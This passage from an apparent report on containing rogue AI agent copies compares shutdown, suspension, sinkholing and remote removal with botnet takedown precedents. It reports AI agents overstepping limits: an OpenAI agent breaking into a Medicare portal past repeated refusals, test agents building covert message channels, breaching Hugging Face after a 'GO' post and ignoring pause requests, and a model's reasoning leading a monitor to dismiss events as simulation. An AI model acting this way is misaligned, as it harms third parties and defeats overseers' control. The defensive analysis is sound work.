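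Anthropic identified this incident and the two others on 24 July, and three days later it tried to notify the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic did not say in July whether anyone had contacted the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. In September it wrote that it had notified all affected parties.

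Counting installations is much easier than finding the owners of the computers involved. A registry's records may show which internet address downloaded a package, but someone still has to trace that address to its owner. Some of the installations came from automated scanners, whose operators may need to do little more than check that nothing leaked. A business that installed the package on a working server would be at much greater risk.

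Anthropic could reconstruct the incident because it had a full record of what its model did. When it tested its newer monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, it found that the monitoring would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Responders would normally have no such record for resident copies on strangers' machines, so if monitoring missed something, they could not search the files for it later.

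### The warning about Medicare sat in a public mailbox

In the Australian case, the owner had no chance to act first. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

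| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past activity |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
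| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the reported weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 24 September.

The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around, so there were signs of the breach to notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent was no longer running when OpenAI sent its warning. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept a way back in, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact relatively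 minor. However, the weakness was still there in September, and anyone else who found it could have used it during the 12 weeks when the agency was unaware of the breach.

OpenAI's email explained what the model had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that it went to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. The email also called the matter a "security vulnerability", which is what such tips are usually about, so a busy reader could have taken it for another report of a possible weakness.

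OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September and that the breach did not come up. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have told those affected much sooner.

### Reaching thousands of owners

Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, yet it took five days to confirm one warning about one portal. With 10,000 hosts, most of the warnings would go to households with nobody to check them. A message from a stranger about an infected device also looks like a common scam. An internet provider is probably a better messenger, because it can match an IP address to a customer and already has a way to contact them. The warning should explain what somebody observed, how the owner can check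 it, and how to confirm the sender's identity without relying on the message itself.

False alarms make this harder. If responders warned everyone the detector in the example flagged, ten out of eleven recipients would have no agent on their machines. Many of them would ignore the next warning. When a result is uncertain, asking the owner to check the machine would be more honest than announcing an infection, and would probably work better.

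A public announcement can reach owners whom nobody has identified and a developer who doesn't know that its agent is responsible. Hugging Face could not have written privately to the company behind the attack because it didn't know which company that was. But an announcement may draw attention to a weakness before the owner has repaired it. OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security concerns are a good reason to leave technical details out of an early announcement, but whatever the law may require, they don't justify making the owner wait, because the owner has to make the repair.

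Waiting would do far more harm if the agent were spreading. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after it internally recorded the Medicare breach. If the agent's copies doubled every three days and did not run short of hosts, their number would grow about 800-fold in 29 days.

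## Cutting off what the copies depend on

Responders can act before the owners of all 10,000 machines have read a warning. An agent needs a model to do its reasoning, a machine to run on and usually a network connection, and many agents also need an address to fetch orders from. Companies supply most of these and can withdraw them without opening the owner's files. Withdrawing them usually disrupts the owner much less than deleting the agent would, but it normally leaves the agent's programs on the machine.

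### Stopping the model

When a developer stops a model on its own servers, the hosts' owners are unaffected, but other customers who use the model lose access to it. A model provider can avoid this by closing only the accounts through which the agent sends its requests. Axios describes a commercial tool, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and block the credentials the agent needs. The wider settings also stop more lawful work.

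Taking away an agent's tools while its model keeps running may achieve very little. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in separate tests used an internal service, meant for installing software, to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had found a new route to the internet and had begun leaving messages in folder names. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The leaders of the clean-up had not known about the messages, so they were not trying to stop the agents from cooperating. Still, the agents replaced what they had lost within days, and they could keep doing so until OpenAI began stopping the tests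 on 19 July.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In August OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as its end goal, so people still had to make the decision then. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% more computing power. If the alert and the staff each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could act for an hour before anyone paused it. That is longer than the roughly 54 minutes a copy needed to make another in Air and colleagues' chain of servers.

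A shutdown rule also depends on monitoring that detects the attack. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but by then OpenAI had studied that incident closely. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

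Pausing is also expensive. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the July incident. A developer with a rival close behind would lose ground by doing the same, so it might look hard for reasons to dismiss an alert as false.

These arrangements apply only to models running on OpenAI's own servers, so they would not stop a resident copy or an agent built on another company's open-weight model.

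### Withdrawing machines, payments and names

A cloud provider can suspend a rented machine, which stops both resident copies and footholds there. The customer's stored files can stay intact for investigators, but the customer's own work on the machine stops too. A small firm that takes bookings through that server may be unable to trade until it has set up a clean one. Suspension won't stop the agent if it already has a copy elsewhere or can rent another machine under a new name. It also depends on the provider's willingness to act quickly on a report from outside.

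Payment companies can close the accounts of an agent that buys its computing power, as the agents in METR's rogue replication paper would. An agent running on hijacked machines would lose little, because it doesn't pay for computing power. Closing accounts works better against human operators who want money. For example, the hijacked TV boxes in Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) earn money by playing advertisements in hidden windows and renting out their owners' home connections. There is little public evidence on how well cutting off payments works. American prosecutors thanked PayPal, among other companies, for help with the March operation described below, but did not say what PayPal had done.

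Domain names are another weak point. Programs on hijacked machines often find their command server (the computer that sends them instructions) by looking up a name such as example.com. If the company that registered the name withdraws it, the programs lose contact with the server, and the machines' owners notice nothing. But operators can spread their names across many countries. The Necurs botnet used names under more than 30 country endings, including those of Germany, Iran, Japan and Russia, according to Shadowserver's *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet*. Responders then need help from the dozens of registries that manage those endings, some in countries whose governments rarely cooperate with one another.

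### The March 2026 seizure of command servers

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure that controlled four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators at the same time. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the number of hijacked devices at more than three million. Most were household devices such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood websites and networks with traffic. Some of these attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

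Seizing a command server works because the program on each device waits for commands. When the commands stop, the device works as an ordinary router or camera again, but the program is still on it. The owner loses nothing and may never find out. The Justice Department said the operation was meant to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent further infections and limit attacks, but did not mention cleaning the devices.

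The American network company Lumen had already tried a milder measure. From October 2025 it discarded all traffic that crossed its network on the way to the botnets' command servers, blocking more than 550 servers in about four months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026). After one of these blocks, the operators moved to another address at the same hosting company. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* (2026) reports that they usually needed only a few hours to set up a replacement.

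Most of the hijacked home devices were still compromised three months after the seizure. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reports that other attackers had installed their own ways in. Kimwolf itself had gone quiet, but more than 20 smaller botnets were competing for the devices it had used. A typical attack now involved 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. Over the year, though, the number of devices taking part in attacks on an average day had grown from about one million to eight or nine million. Nokia sells protection against such attacks and warns that its figures are estimates for a fast-changing situation.

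Counts of very large attacks don't clearly show whether the seizure worked. Cloudflare (2026), whose network shields many websites, stopped 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the seizure. In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 and suggested that the police action might explain the fall. If so, the effect took months to appear, and there were still almost twice as many of these attacks as in the first quarter. The figures don't show how many there would have been if police had left the four botnets alone, and there could have been more.

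Some of the operators had prepared for a seizure. Palo Alto Networks' *Kimwolf v7* describes a new version of Kimwolf that researchers found on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure. It looks up its command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record with identical copies on thousands of computers around the world. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that this leaves police with no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize. If the lookup fails, the program tries a server hidden behind the anonymity network Tor. Its developers added these backups after responders took down their domains twice in December 2025.

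Internet providers could block the five public services through which the malware reads the blockchain, but those services have many lawful users. Palo Alto Networks therefore recommends watching for household devices that contact them, since such devices rarely have a good reason to do so. The seizure did not put the method out of use. Nokia called Kimwolf inactive in June, but CyberScoop reported in August that the new version was running, possibly under different people.

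Responders do better when they cut every channel at once. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how, on 26 May 2026, the security firm and its partners struck all four command channels of a botnet that targeted software developers. Earlier reports had called the botnet unkillable, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*. Its channels included a public blockchain and the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If one channel had survived, the operators could have used it to send the infected machines new addresses.

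A single operation may not be enough. In the autumn, Google led a similar operation against XCPE, a backdoor in more than 1.3 million TV boxes. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, Google expects a significant effect but concludes that a lasting effect will take continued action against the operators' infrastructure.

### Sality, a botnet with no central controller

The Sality malware had infected Windows computers since 2003. Infected computers passed orders directly to one another, so there was no command server that police could seize to end it. To disrupt it, CrowdStrike and its partners built a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that hijacked machines connect to instead of their controller or one another. They began the operation on 31 August 2026, while American and European authorities acted against related domains. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the operation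 worked.

Each computer infected with Sality kept a list of "super peers", which were infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they were still online and gradually dropped those that didn't answer. Sality never verified the identity of machines that joined the network, so any computer that gave the right replies could take part. CrowdStrike used this to make infected computers drop the real super peers from their lists and add sinkholes. It could not contact most infected computers because they were behind firewalls, so it emptied their lists when they contacted a sinkhole during their regular checks. Once a computer had no real peers left, the operator could not send it anything.

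The operation changed the malware's list of contacts on the owners' computers but left their files and programs alone. The owners also lost a little privacy, because a sinkhole records the internet address of every machine that connects to it. Those records are useful for warning people. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that collects data on infected machines, is working with internet providers and response teams to identify and notify victims.

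The computers remained infected. Smith notes in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* that CrowdStrike first counted more than 15,000 and later raised this to more than 33,000. Programs that Sality had already installed kept running. The main one in recent years waits for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's, so an owner who hasn't cleaned the computer may still lose a payment. Sality also attaches itself to program files and spreads through shared folders and USB drives. It doesn't need orders from anyone to spread this way, so the sinkhole didn't stop it.

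After a sinkhole is set up, cleaning the infected devices can take years. The FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, which infected routers and similar devices, in May 2018. In February 2022, Shadowserver was still sending daily reports of infected devices so that their owners or network operators could clean them.

### Filtering or cutting the connection

An internet provider can block traffic between its customers and known command servers. Nokia describes a network operator that put about 200 of these blocking rules on one router and stopped roughly a terabit of attack traffic. A Latin American provider saw a similar drop in attack traffic as soon as it turned on this kind of filter on 7 May. The devices stayed infected but did nothing without commands from the servers, and customers would hardly have noticed a change.

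Filtering fails when the provider doesn't know which addresses to block, or when lawful users need the same addresses. The operators of BADBOX 3.0 keep their programs on public sites where developers share code, with backups on a second platform and on their own server. If a provider blocked the public sites, its customers who develop software would lose access to them, and the infected boxes could still download the programs through a relay that the operators run.

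Quarantining the whole household doesn't require knowing any addresses, and it works against agents that disguise their traffic. But everyone in the home loses the connection, which they may need for work, school or phone calls. In some homes the loss could be dangerous. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that Google found telehealth equipment among the devices infected with XCPE. If a clinic monitors a patient over the internet, cutting the connection because of an infected television box could do more harm than leaving the box online.

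An internet provider can reduce the harm of disconnecting a customer by phoning first and by leaving emergency calls, medical services and software updates open. It often can't tell which device in the home is infected, since they usually all share one internet address, so it may have to cut off every device or ask the customer to unplug them one at a time. Some providers put many households behind a single address. A website that blocked that address would turn them all away, and only the provider could identify the household with the infected device.

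### What would still work on a resident copy

The devices in the four botnets followed their controllers' orders. A resident copy might have no controller and carry its own instructions, and several of these measures would then achieve nothing.

| Measure | Agent whose model runs elsewhere | Whole resident copy with no controller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops the model | Stops every copy, if the developer runs the model | No effect |
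| Cloud provider suspends the machine | Stops the agent on that machine | Stops the copy on that machine |
| Payment companies close accounts | Stops it from buying model access or machines | Little effect on a hijacked machine |
| Police seize command servers | Stops new orders, if it relies on them | No effect |
| Defenders build a sinkhole | Cuts it off from its controller | Works only if copies rely on one another and accept strangers |
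| Internet provider filters traffic | Blocks known addresses | Slows the spread, if the provider can recognise the traffic |
| Internet provider quarantines the host | Stops the agent, if it can't reach a model | Stops the spread from that host, but not the copy |

Only suspension and quarantine would reliably increase *d*, the removal rate in the formula for the race between copying and removal. Providers can suspend or quarantine only hosts that somebody has found.

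Quarantine also stops an agent from learning new attacks online. Guan and colleagues' worm broke into some machines using newly published security warnings, which a copy without a connection could not read. But for a copy that fits on one machine, quarantine is only a temporary measure until somebody removes the copy.

An agent that can reason about a disruption would probably also recover from it faster than criminals do. Kimwolf's developers had a version with backup channels running about two months after the December takedowns. OpenAI's agents replaced their lost message board in about three days without human help. They had far more computing power than a copy running on a few television boxes would, so such a copy would probably take longer. A copy on a powerful server could take less time.

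Sality is the closest precedent for a network of resident copies, but it had two weaknesses that capable agents could avoid. It never checked who was joining the network, and its operator could not fix this because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Agents could use cryptographic keys to recognise one another, agree on fallback meeting places and rewrite their own software after an attack, so a sinkhole that worked against them once might not work again.

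In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" on the agents' message board. Responders who gained access to such a board might be able to post an order to stop. This would be unreliable, since some of the agents ignored other agents' requests to pause, and a false order could have unintended effects. It may also work less well in future, because OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should make them harder for other agents to recruit, but also harder for responders to mislead.

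### Chips that need a renewable licence

A resident copy can run without its developer, a controller or the internet, but it always needs a processor. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation.

Such a chip would check a digitally signed licence that expires unless the issuer, perhaps the manufacturer or a regulator, regularly renews it. Without a renewal, the chip would stop or slow down. Responders who learned that an agent was running on a particular chip could ask the issuer not to renew its licence. They would not need access to the machine, and the copy could be offline or in any country. The owner would keep every file but could not use the chip for anything until the issuer restored the licence.

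A hijacked chip would normally have a valid licence, because its owner is a legitimate customer. The system would do nothing until somebody identified the chip, and even then the agent could keep running until the current licence expired. With 30-day licences, the wait for expiry would average 15 days, during which copies that doubled every three days would multiply 32-fold. One-day licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but a technical failure at the issuer could then stop lawful work everywhere within a day. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep an agent's chips running indefinitely.

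Versions of the technology exist, but according to Axios they would have to become much harder to tamper with. Countries with access to advanced chips would also need to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip, since an agent could otherwise move to chips without it. Even a perfect agreement would cover only new chips. GPUs already in data centres would keep working without a licence unless their owners accepted an update that required one, and for years there would be enough of these GPUs to run a very large number of copies.

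The proposal covers cutting-edge AI chips, not cheap devices such as the television boxes, costing about $55 each, on which Zhou and Freeman ran a model. Extending licences to every processor would let the issuer shut down most of the world's household electronics. It would also rely on device makers, some of which may be complicit. Google concluded with high confidence that Videostrong, which made many of the XCPE boxes, deliberately built the backdoor into them. Google has barred the company from making certified Android devices, but this doesn't affect the boxes already in people's homes.

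## Removing copies from the owner's machine

Quarantine and suspension leave the agent's files on the machine. The owner will eventually want to use it again, so someone has to remove them. Responses range from asking the owner to delete the files, which is the mildest, to permanently disabling the device, which is the harshest. No remote removal of an AI agent from strangers' computers is publicly known, so the evidence comes from ordinary malware.

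### Asking the owner

Owners may delete whatever they like from their own machines, know which programs belong there, and can pick a convenient time to remove the rest. In early 2021, hackers exploited new weaknesses in Microsoft Exchange, software that runs organisations' email, and left web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small file that lets an outsider run commands on a server, and intruders typically use it as a foothold. Microsoft and others released updates and detection tools in March. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, owners removed the shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds of shells remained at the end of the month. One group of hackers had given each shell its own name and location, which may have made them harder to find.

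Owners need instructions that fit the program they have. Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and usually used them to mine cryptocurrency. In *Putting an end to Retadup* (Gen Digital, 2019), the antivirus company Avast reports that the five most popular YouTube videos on removing it had more than 250,000 views. The videos helped people whose version used file names they could search for. Other versions used random names, and Avast found no tutorials for those. Hundreds of people also complained to Avast that its software had wrongly flagged their folder shortcuts, which the worm had in fact planted.

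Cleaning can cost the owner a lot. The malware Emotet got into a North Carolina school district's network in 2017, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than $1.4 million in losses and an outage of about two weeks. A household with an infected television box would more likely reset it to factory settings. That should remove whatever an agent had stored there, but not a weakness in the original software or a backdoor that the manufacturer built in.

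### Updates from the manufacturer

A manufacturer's update can remove a program and repair the weakness that let it in, all in one step, on devices whose owners have already agreed to receive updates. The manufacturer can also test the update on every model it sells, which an outside agency would struggle to do.

Owners have to install some fixes themselves. In February 2022, American and British agencies warned that Russian hackers had taken over network devices made by WatchGuard, and the company released tools for finding and removing the malware the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the warning urged owners to run these tools and update their devices, so success depended on owners reading it. Manufacturers also stop supporting old products, and most of the routers in a botnet that Chinese state hackers used in 2023 no longer received updates.

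Even a routine update can do serious damage, and a removal program written in a hurry, for machines its developers have never seen, could easily do worse. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at hospitals and airlines. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### Stop commands through the malware's own channel

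Police can sometimes stop malware that accepts remote commands by sending it commands of their own. Coreflood, which recorded what people typed in order to steal from their bank accounts, had infected more than two million computers over about a decade. In April 2011 the FBI obtained a court order and replaced the botnet's command servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer in the United States contacted the FBI's server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped the program from running. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that switching the old servers off would not have been enough, because Coreflood kept collecting data when it got no response.

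The command worked because Coreflood did not check who sent it. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that many newer botnets did.

At first the FBI only stopped Coreflood without deleting it, and owners could opt out if they wanted to keep it. Stopping it still helped, because Coreflood had stayed ahead of antivirus software by updating itself and couldn't do that while it was stopped. One hospital network found the program on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate and repair them without also having to prevent further theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International* reports that the botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States. It attributes the decline to antivirus detection and to owners who cleaned their computers after the FBI and internet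 providers notified them. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* gives a later figure of more than 95%.

The FBI later deleted Coreflood only for owners who agreed in writing. It sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of about two dozen victims, none of whom reported any problems, according to Krebs on Security (2011). If each command went to a different computer, that is about 800 computers per victim. Asking for consent can therefore be practical when a few organisations own many of the hosts, but it does little for households. The FBI could not identify every owner, and it told the court that Coreflood would start running again on the remaining computers once the FBI switched off its server.

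Avast found a flaw in the Retadup worm's communications that let a command server make the worm destroy itself. In 2019, French police took over a command server in France and used the flaw. The method didn't require running new code on victims' computers, so less could go wrong, and Avast had first tested it on its own machines. By late August, the operation had neutralised more than 850,000 infections.

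In January 2021, German police used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a police file in place of the next version of Emotet. The file cut the computers off from the criminals, connected them to a police server and was set to uninstall itself on 25 April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the police as saying they wanted to collect evidence and identify the affected systems so that users could clean them thoroughly. Thorough cleaning mattered because Emotet had often installed other malware, which the police file did not remove.

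Published figures for the Emotet operation differ widely. American investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. SecurityWeek wrote that Emotet was being removed from roughly one million computers in April 2021. German police said they had redirected more than 50,000 systems to their server. That figure is the best guide to how many machines the police file reached.

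Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security firm Malwarebytes, found a small fault in it. It removed the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the program file to another folder. An earlier analysis had wrongly given the removal date as March because the code counts months from zero. Emotet's operators were rebuilding their botnet by November 2021.

In August 2023 the FBI took over the servers of Qakbot, malware that gave ransomware gangs access to companies, and sent infected computers an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says the FBI identified more than 700,000 apparently infected computers, but doesn't say how many ran the uninstaller. Qakbot's servers had to prove their identity with a certificate, and Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* infers that the authorities had obtained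 one.

The uninstaller sent Qakbot a quit command that the malware's developers had written. It did not need to delete anything, because Qakbot avoided detection by erasing its own file and startup entry whenever it began running, and restored them only when the user shut the computer down. If Qakbot quit before then, nothing was left to start again. However, Eckardt (2023), in *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis*, found that the uninstaller would crash on computers without a certain Microsoft component, which older versions of Windows might lack. Versions of Qakbot from before November 2022 could not process the instruction to run the uninstaller. Eckardt thought these faults would matter little, since most people used newer systems and the police controlled the servers.

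### Deleting files under a court order

American authorities have also deleted files from private machines without the owners' prior knowledge. They usually send the deletion command through the same access the intruder used.

| Operation | What the FBI removed or changed | What it left | How it told owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | One hacking group's remaining web shells | The weaknesses in Exchange, and any other tools the hackers had installed | By email, or through a provider |
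| KV-botnet routers, 2023 | The malware; also blocked its connections temporarily | Outdated routers with known weaknesses | Directly, or through a provider |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | The malware and the files it had created | Any copies on USB drives | Through internet providers |
| Operation Masquerade routers, 2026 | False network settings; also blocked the original way in | Outdated software that the owner still had to update | Through internet providers |

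The Exchange operation was the simplest. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then had the server delete the file at the shell's exact location. The FBI said in a notice that it removed shells from as many systems as it could, which suggests that it missed some. If an owner did nothing afterwards, other hackers could still break into the server.

KV-botnet was the network of outdated routers that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon used to disguise attacks on American infrastructure. Its malware existed only in a router's working memory, so a restart removed it. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, a restart also undid the FBI's protection against reinfection, so anyone could hijack the router again.

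Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that the hackers worked for eight hours on 8 December 2023 and almost ten the next day, and contacted about 3,000 devices within a few days. More than 2,100 were NetGear firewalls of a single type, about a third of that type online. Lumen interprets this as an attempt to win the network back. This is uncertain because Lumen had to infer when the FBI's operation began, and the hackers had set up backup servers and attacked some firewalls the day before a judge signed the first warrant. Lumen blocked the new servers, and by the end of January it considered the main part of the botnet inactive.

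PlugX is malware that Chinese hackers used for spying, and one version spreads through USB drives. The French security company Sekoia took control of its server and found that the malware's encryption was weak. Aime and Meslay (2024) explain in *Unplugging PlugX* that half of the key was in the malware and the server supplied the other half. Sekoia could therefore tell the malware to delete itself. It could also send a program that cleaned infected USB drives and restored their files, but only on drives that were plugged in at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. Infected drives that were not plugged in could start the infection again.

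The FBI used the self-delete command, which made PlugX remove the files it had created, stop running and then erase itself, as Courthouse News reported. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* that the FBI had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Says It Made Malware Delete Itself From Americans' Computers*. One computer can use many addresses over 16 months, so comparing these figures doesn't show what share of infected computers the FBI missed. But a computer that stayed switched off during the operation would have stayed infected.

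Other governments were more cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in removal and ten went through with it. In that campaign, Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. That is almost 11 commands per address, so many computers must have shared an address or received the command repeatedly, and the number of commands is a poor measure of how many computers were cleaned.

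In April 2026 the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted Russian military intelligence. The Russians had changed settings on home and office routers so that some people trying to reach their email were sent to an imitation site that stole their passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI entered the routers the same way the Russians had. It restored the settings and then blocked that way in, which the Exchange operation had not attempted. Owners can reverse the FBI's changes with a factory reset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, though this would presumably also let intruders back in. iTnews reports that thousands of routers were involved, but MeriTalk notes that officials gave no number.

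The most recent removal was in November 2026 and involved Gootloader, malware that has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced its removal from just over 100 servers, including hijacked websites. Shadowserver worked with internet providers to notify victims more widely and help them clean up their systems. The same split would suit Guan and colleagues' worm. Responders could remotely remove it only from the machines that run its model and leave owners to clean their own cameras and television boxes.

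Before the KV-botnet, PlugX and Masquerade operations, the government tested its commands and concluded that they did not disturb the machines' normal functions. Those conclusions come from the agencies that ran the operations. The announcements of the Exchange and Qakbot operations mention no tests, although there may have been some. Outside analysts examined the removal programs for Emotet and Qakbot and found a minor fault in each. So far such faults have kept removals from fully working, and there is no public report of a ruined machine, but the programs had very little to do.

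### A worm that repairs other people's computers

Responders who cannot reach enough machines one by one might be tempted to release a counter-worm, which would need no list of hosts and could spread as fast as the agent.

In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a weakness in Windows, an unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), to remove it. Welchia entered computers through the same weakness, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It was meant to delete itself in 2004. On a single computer, Welchia was more thorough than most of the FBI's operations because it also tried to close the weakness.

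The harm came from Welchia's spreading. It searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged whole networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in system. In September it forced the State Department to suspend its system for checking visa applicants. It also entered computers that had never had Blaster. No owner had agreed to it or been warned, and its author could not recall it once the damage became clear.

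A counter-worm could be made safer by having it spread more slowly and get a server's approval before each step, but the agent could attack that server, and a hospital's security staff would still see an unknown program breaking in. Welchia could also be programmed in advance with the weakness to use and the file to delete. Against an agent that finds a different way into each machine, a counter-worm would have to work out what to do on each one, which would make it much harder to test.

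### Disabling the device

BrickerBot, which the security firm Radware discovered in April 2017, looked for the kind of devices that Mirai hijacked, such as cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. It overwrote their storage and cut their internet connection. Some owners could recover by reinstalling the device's software, but others had to buy a new device. BrickerBot's anonymous author wanted to get insecure devices off the internet before criminals could use them, and claimed in December 2017 to have disabled more than ten million, a number nobody has confirmed. The author also claimed responsibility for an attack that summer that disconnected more than 60,000 modems in India.

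A broken camera can't host an agent, so this method works even on devices that nobody can repair. But BrickerBot attacked insecure devices whether or not anyone had hijacked them, and it gave owners no warning. An owner whose camera stopped working had no reason to suspect its password, and might replace it with another just like it. BrickerBot's author also couldn't know what depended on each device, such as a shop's card reader or a patient's alarm that connected through a modem.

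A manufacturer can disable a device far more carefully. In December 2016 Samsung released an update to stop the Galaxy Note 7 phones still in use in the United States from charging, because their batteries could catch fire. Samsung knew which phones it was disabling. It had warned the owners for months and offered them refunds, and more than 90% had already returned their phones. Even so, the phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, because customers with no other phone might be unable to call for help in an emergency.

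### Deleting weights that the owner may need

Deleting a weight file does not stop a model that is already running from memory. On Linux, which most servers run, the file's contents also stay on the disk until the program using them closes. Responders therefore have to stop the program first, along with anything that would restart it. For example, the cryptocurrency miner that came with the Retadup worm had a companion program that restarted it whenever it closed.

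Nobody wants a web shell, so the FBI could safely delete every one it found at a listed location. A model's weight file may be on a machine lawfully, as Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 was, and an agent might be using a model that the owner installed for other work. Deleting the file would then break the owner's software and leave the agent's instructions in place, ready to use with another model. Deleting the instructions on sight is also risky, because some people run OpenClaw agents on purpose, and those agents' text files may contain notes their owners need.

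When there is doubt, responders could remove what clearly belongs to the intruder, such as its startup entries and stolen credentials, and let the owner decide what to do with the weights. If the agent came back, it would not have to download the weights again, which would save it about two and a half hours for a 119-gigabyte file at 100 megabits a second. That advantage is considerable if nobody has repaired the machine in the meantime, but small otherwise.

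### Copies that differ and restore one another

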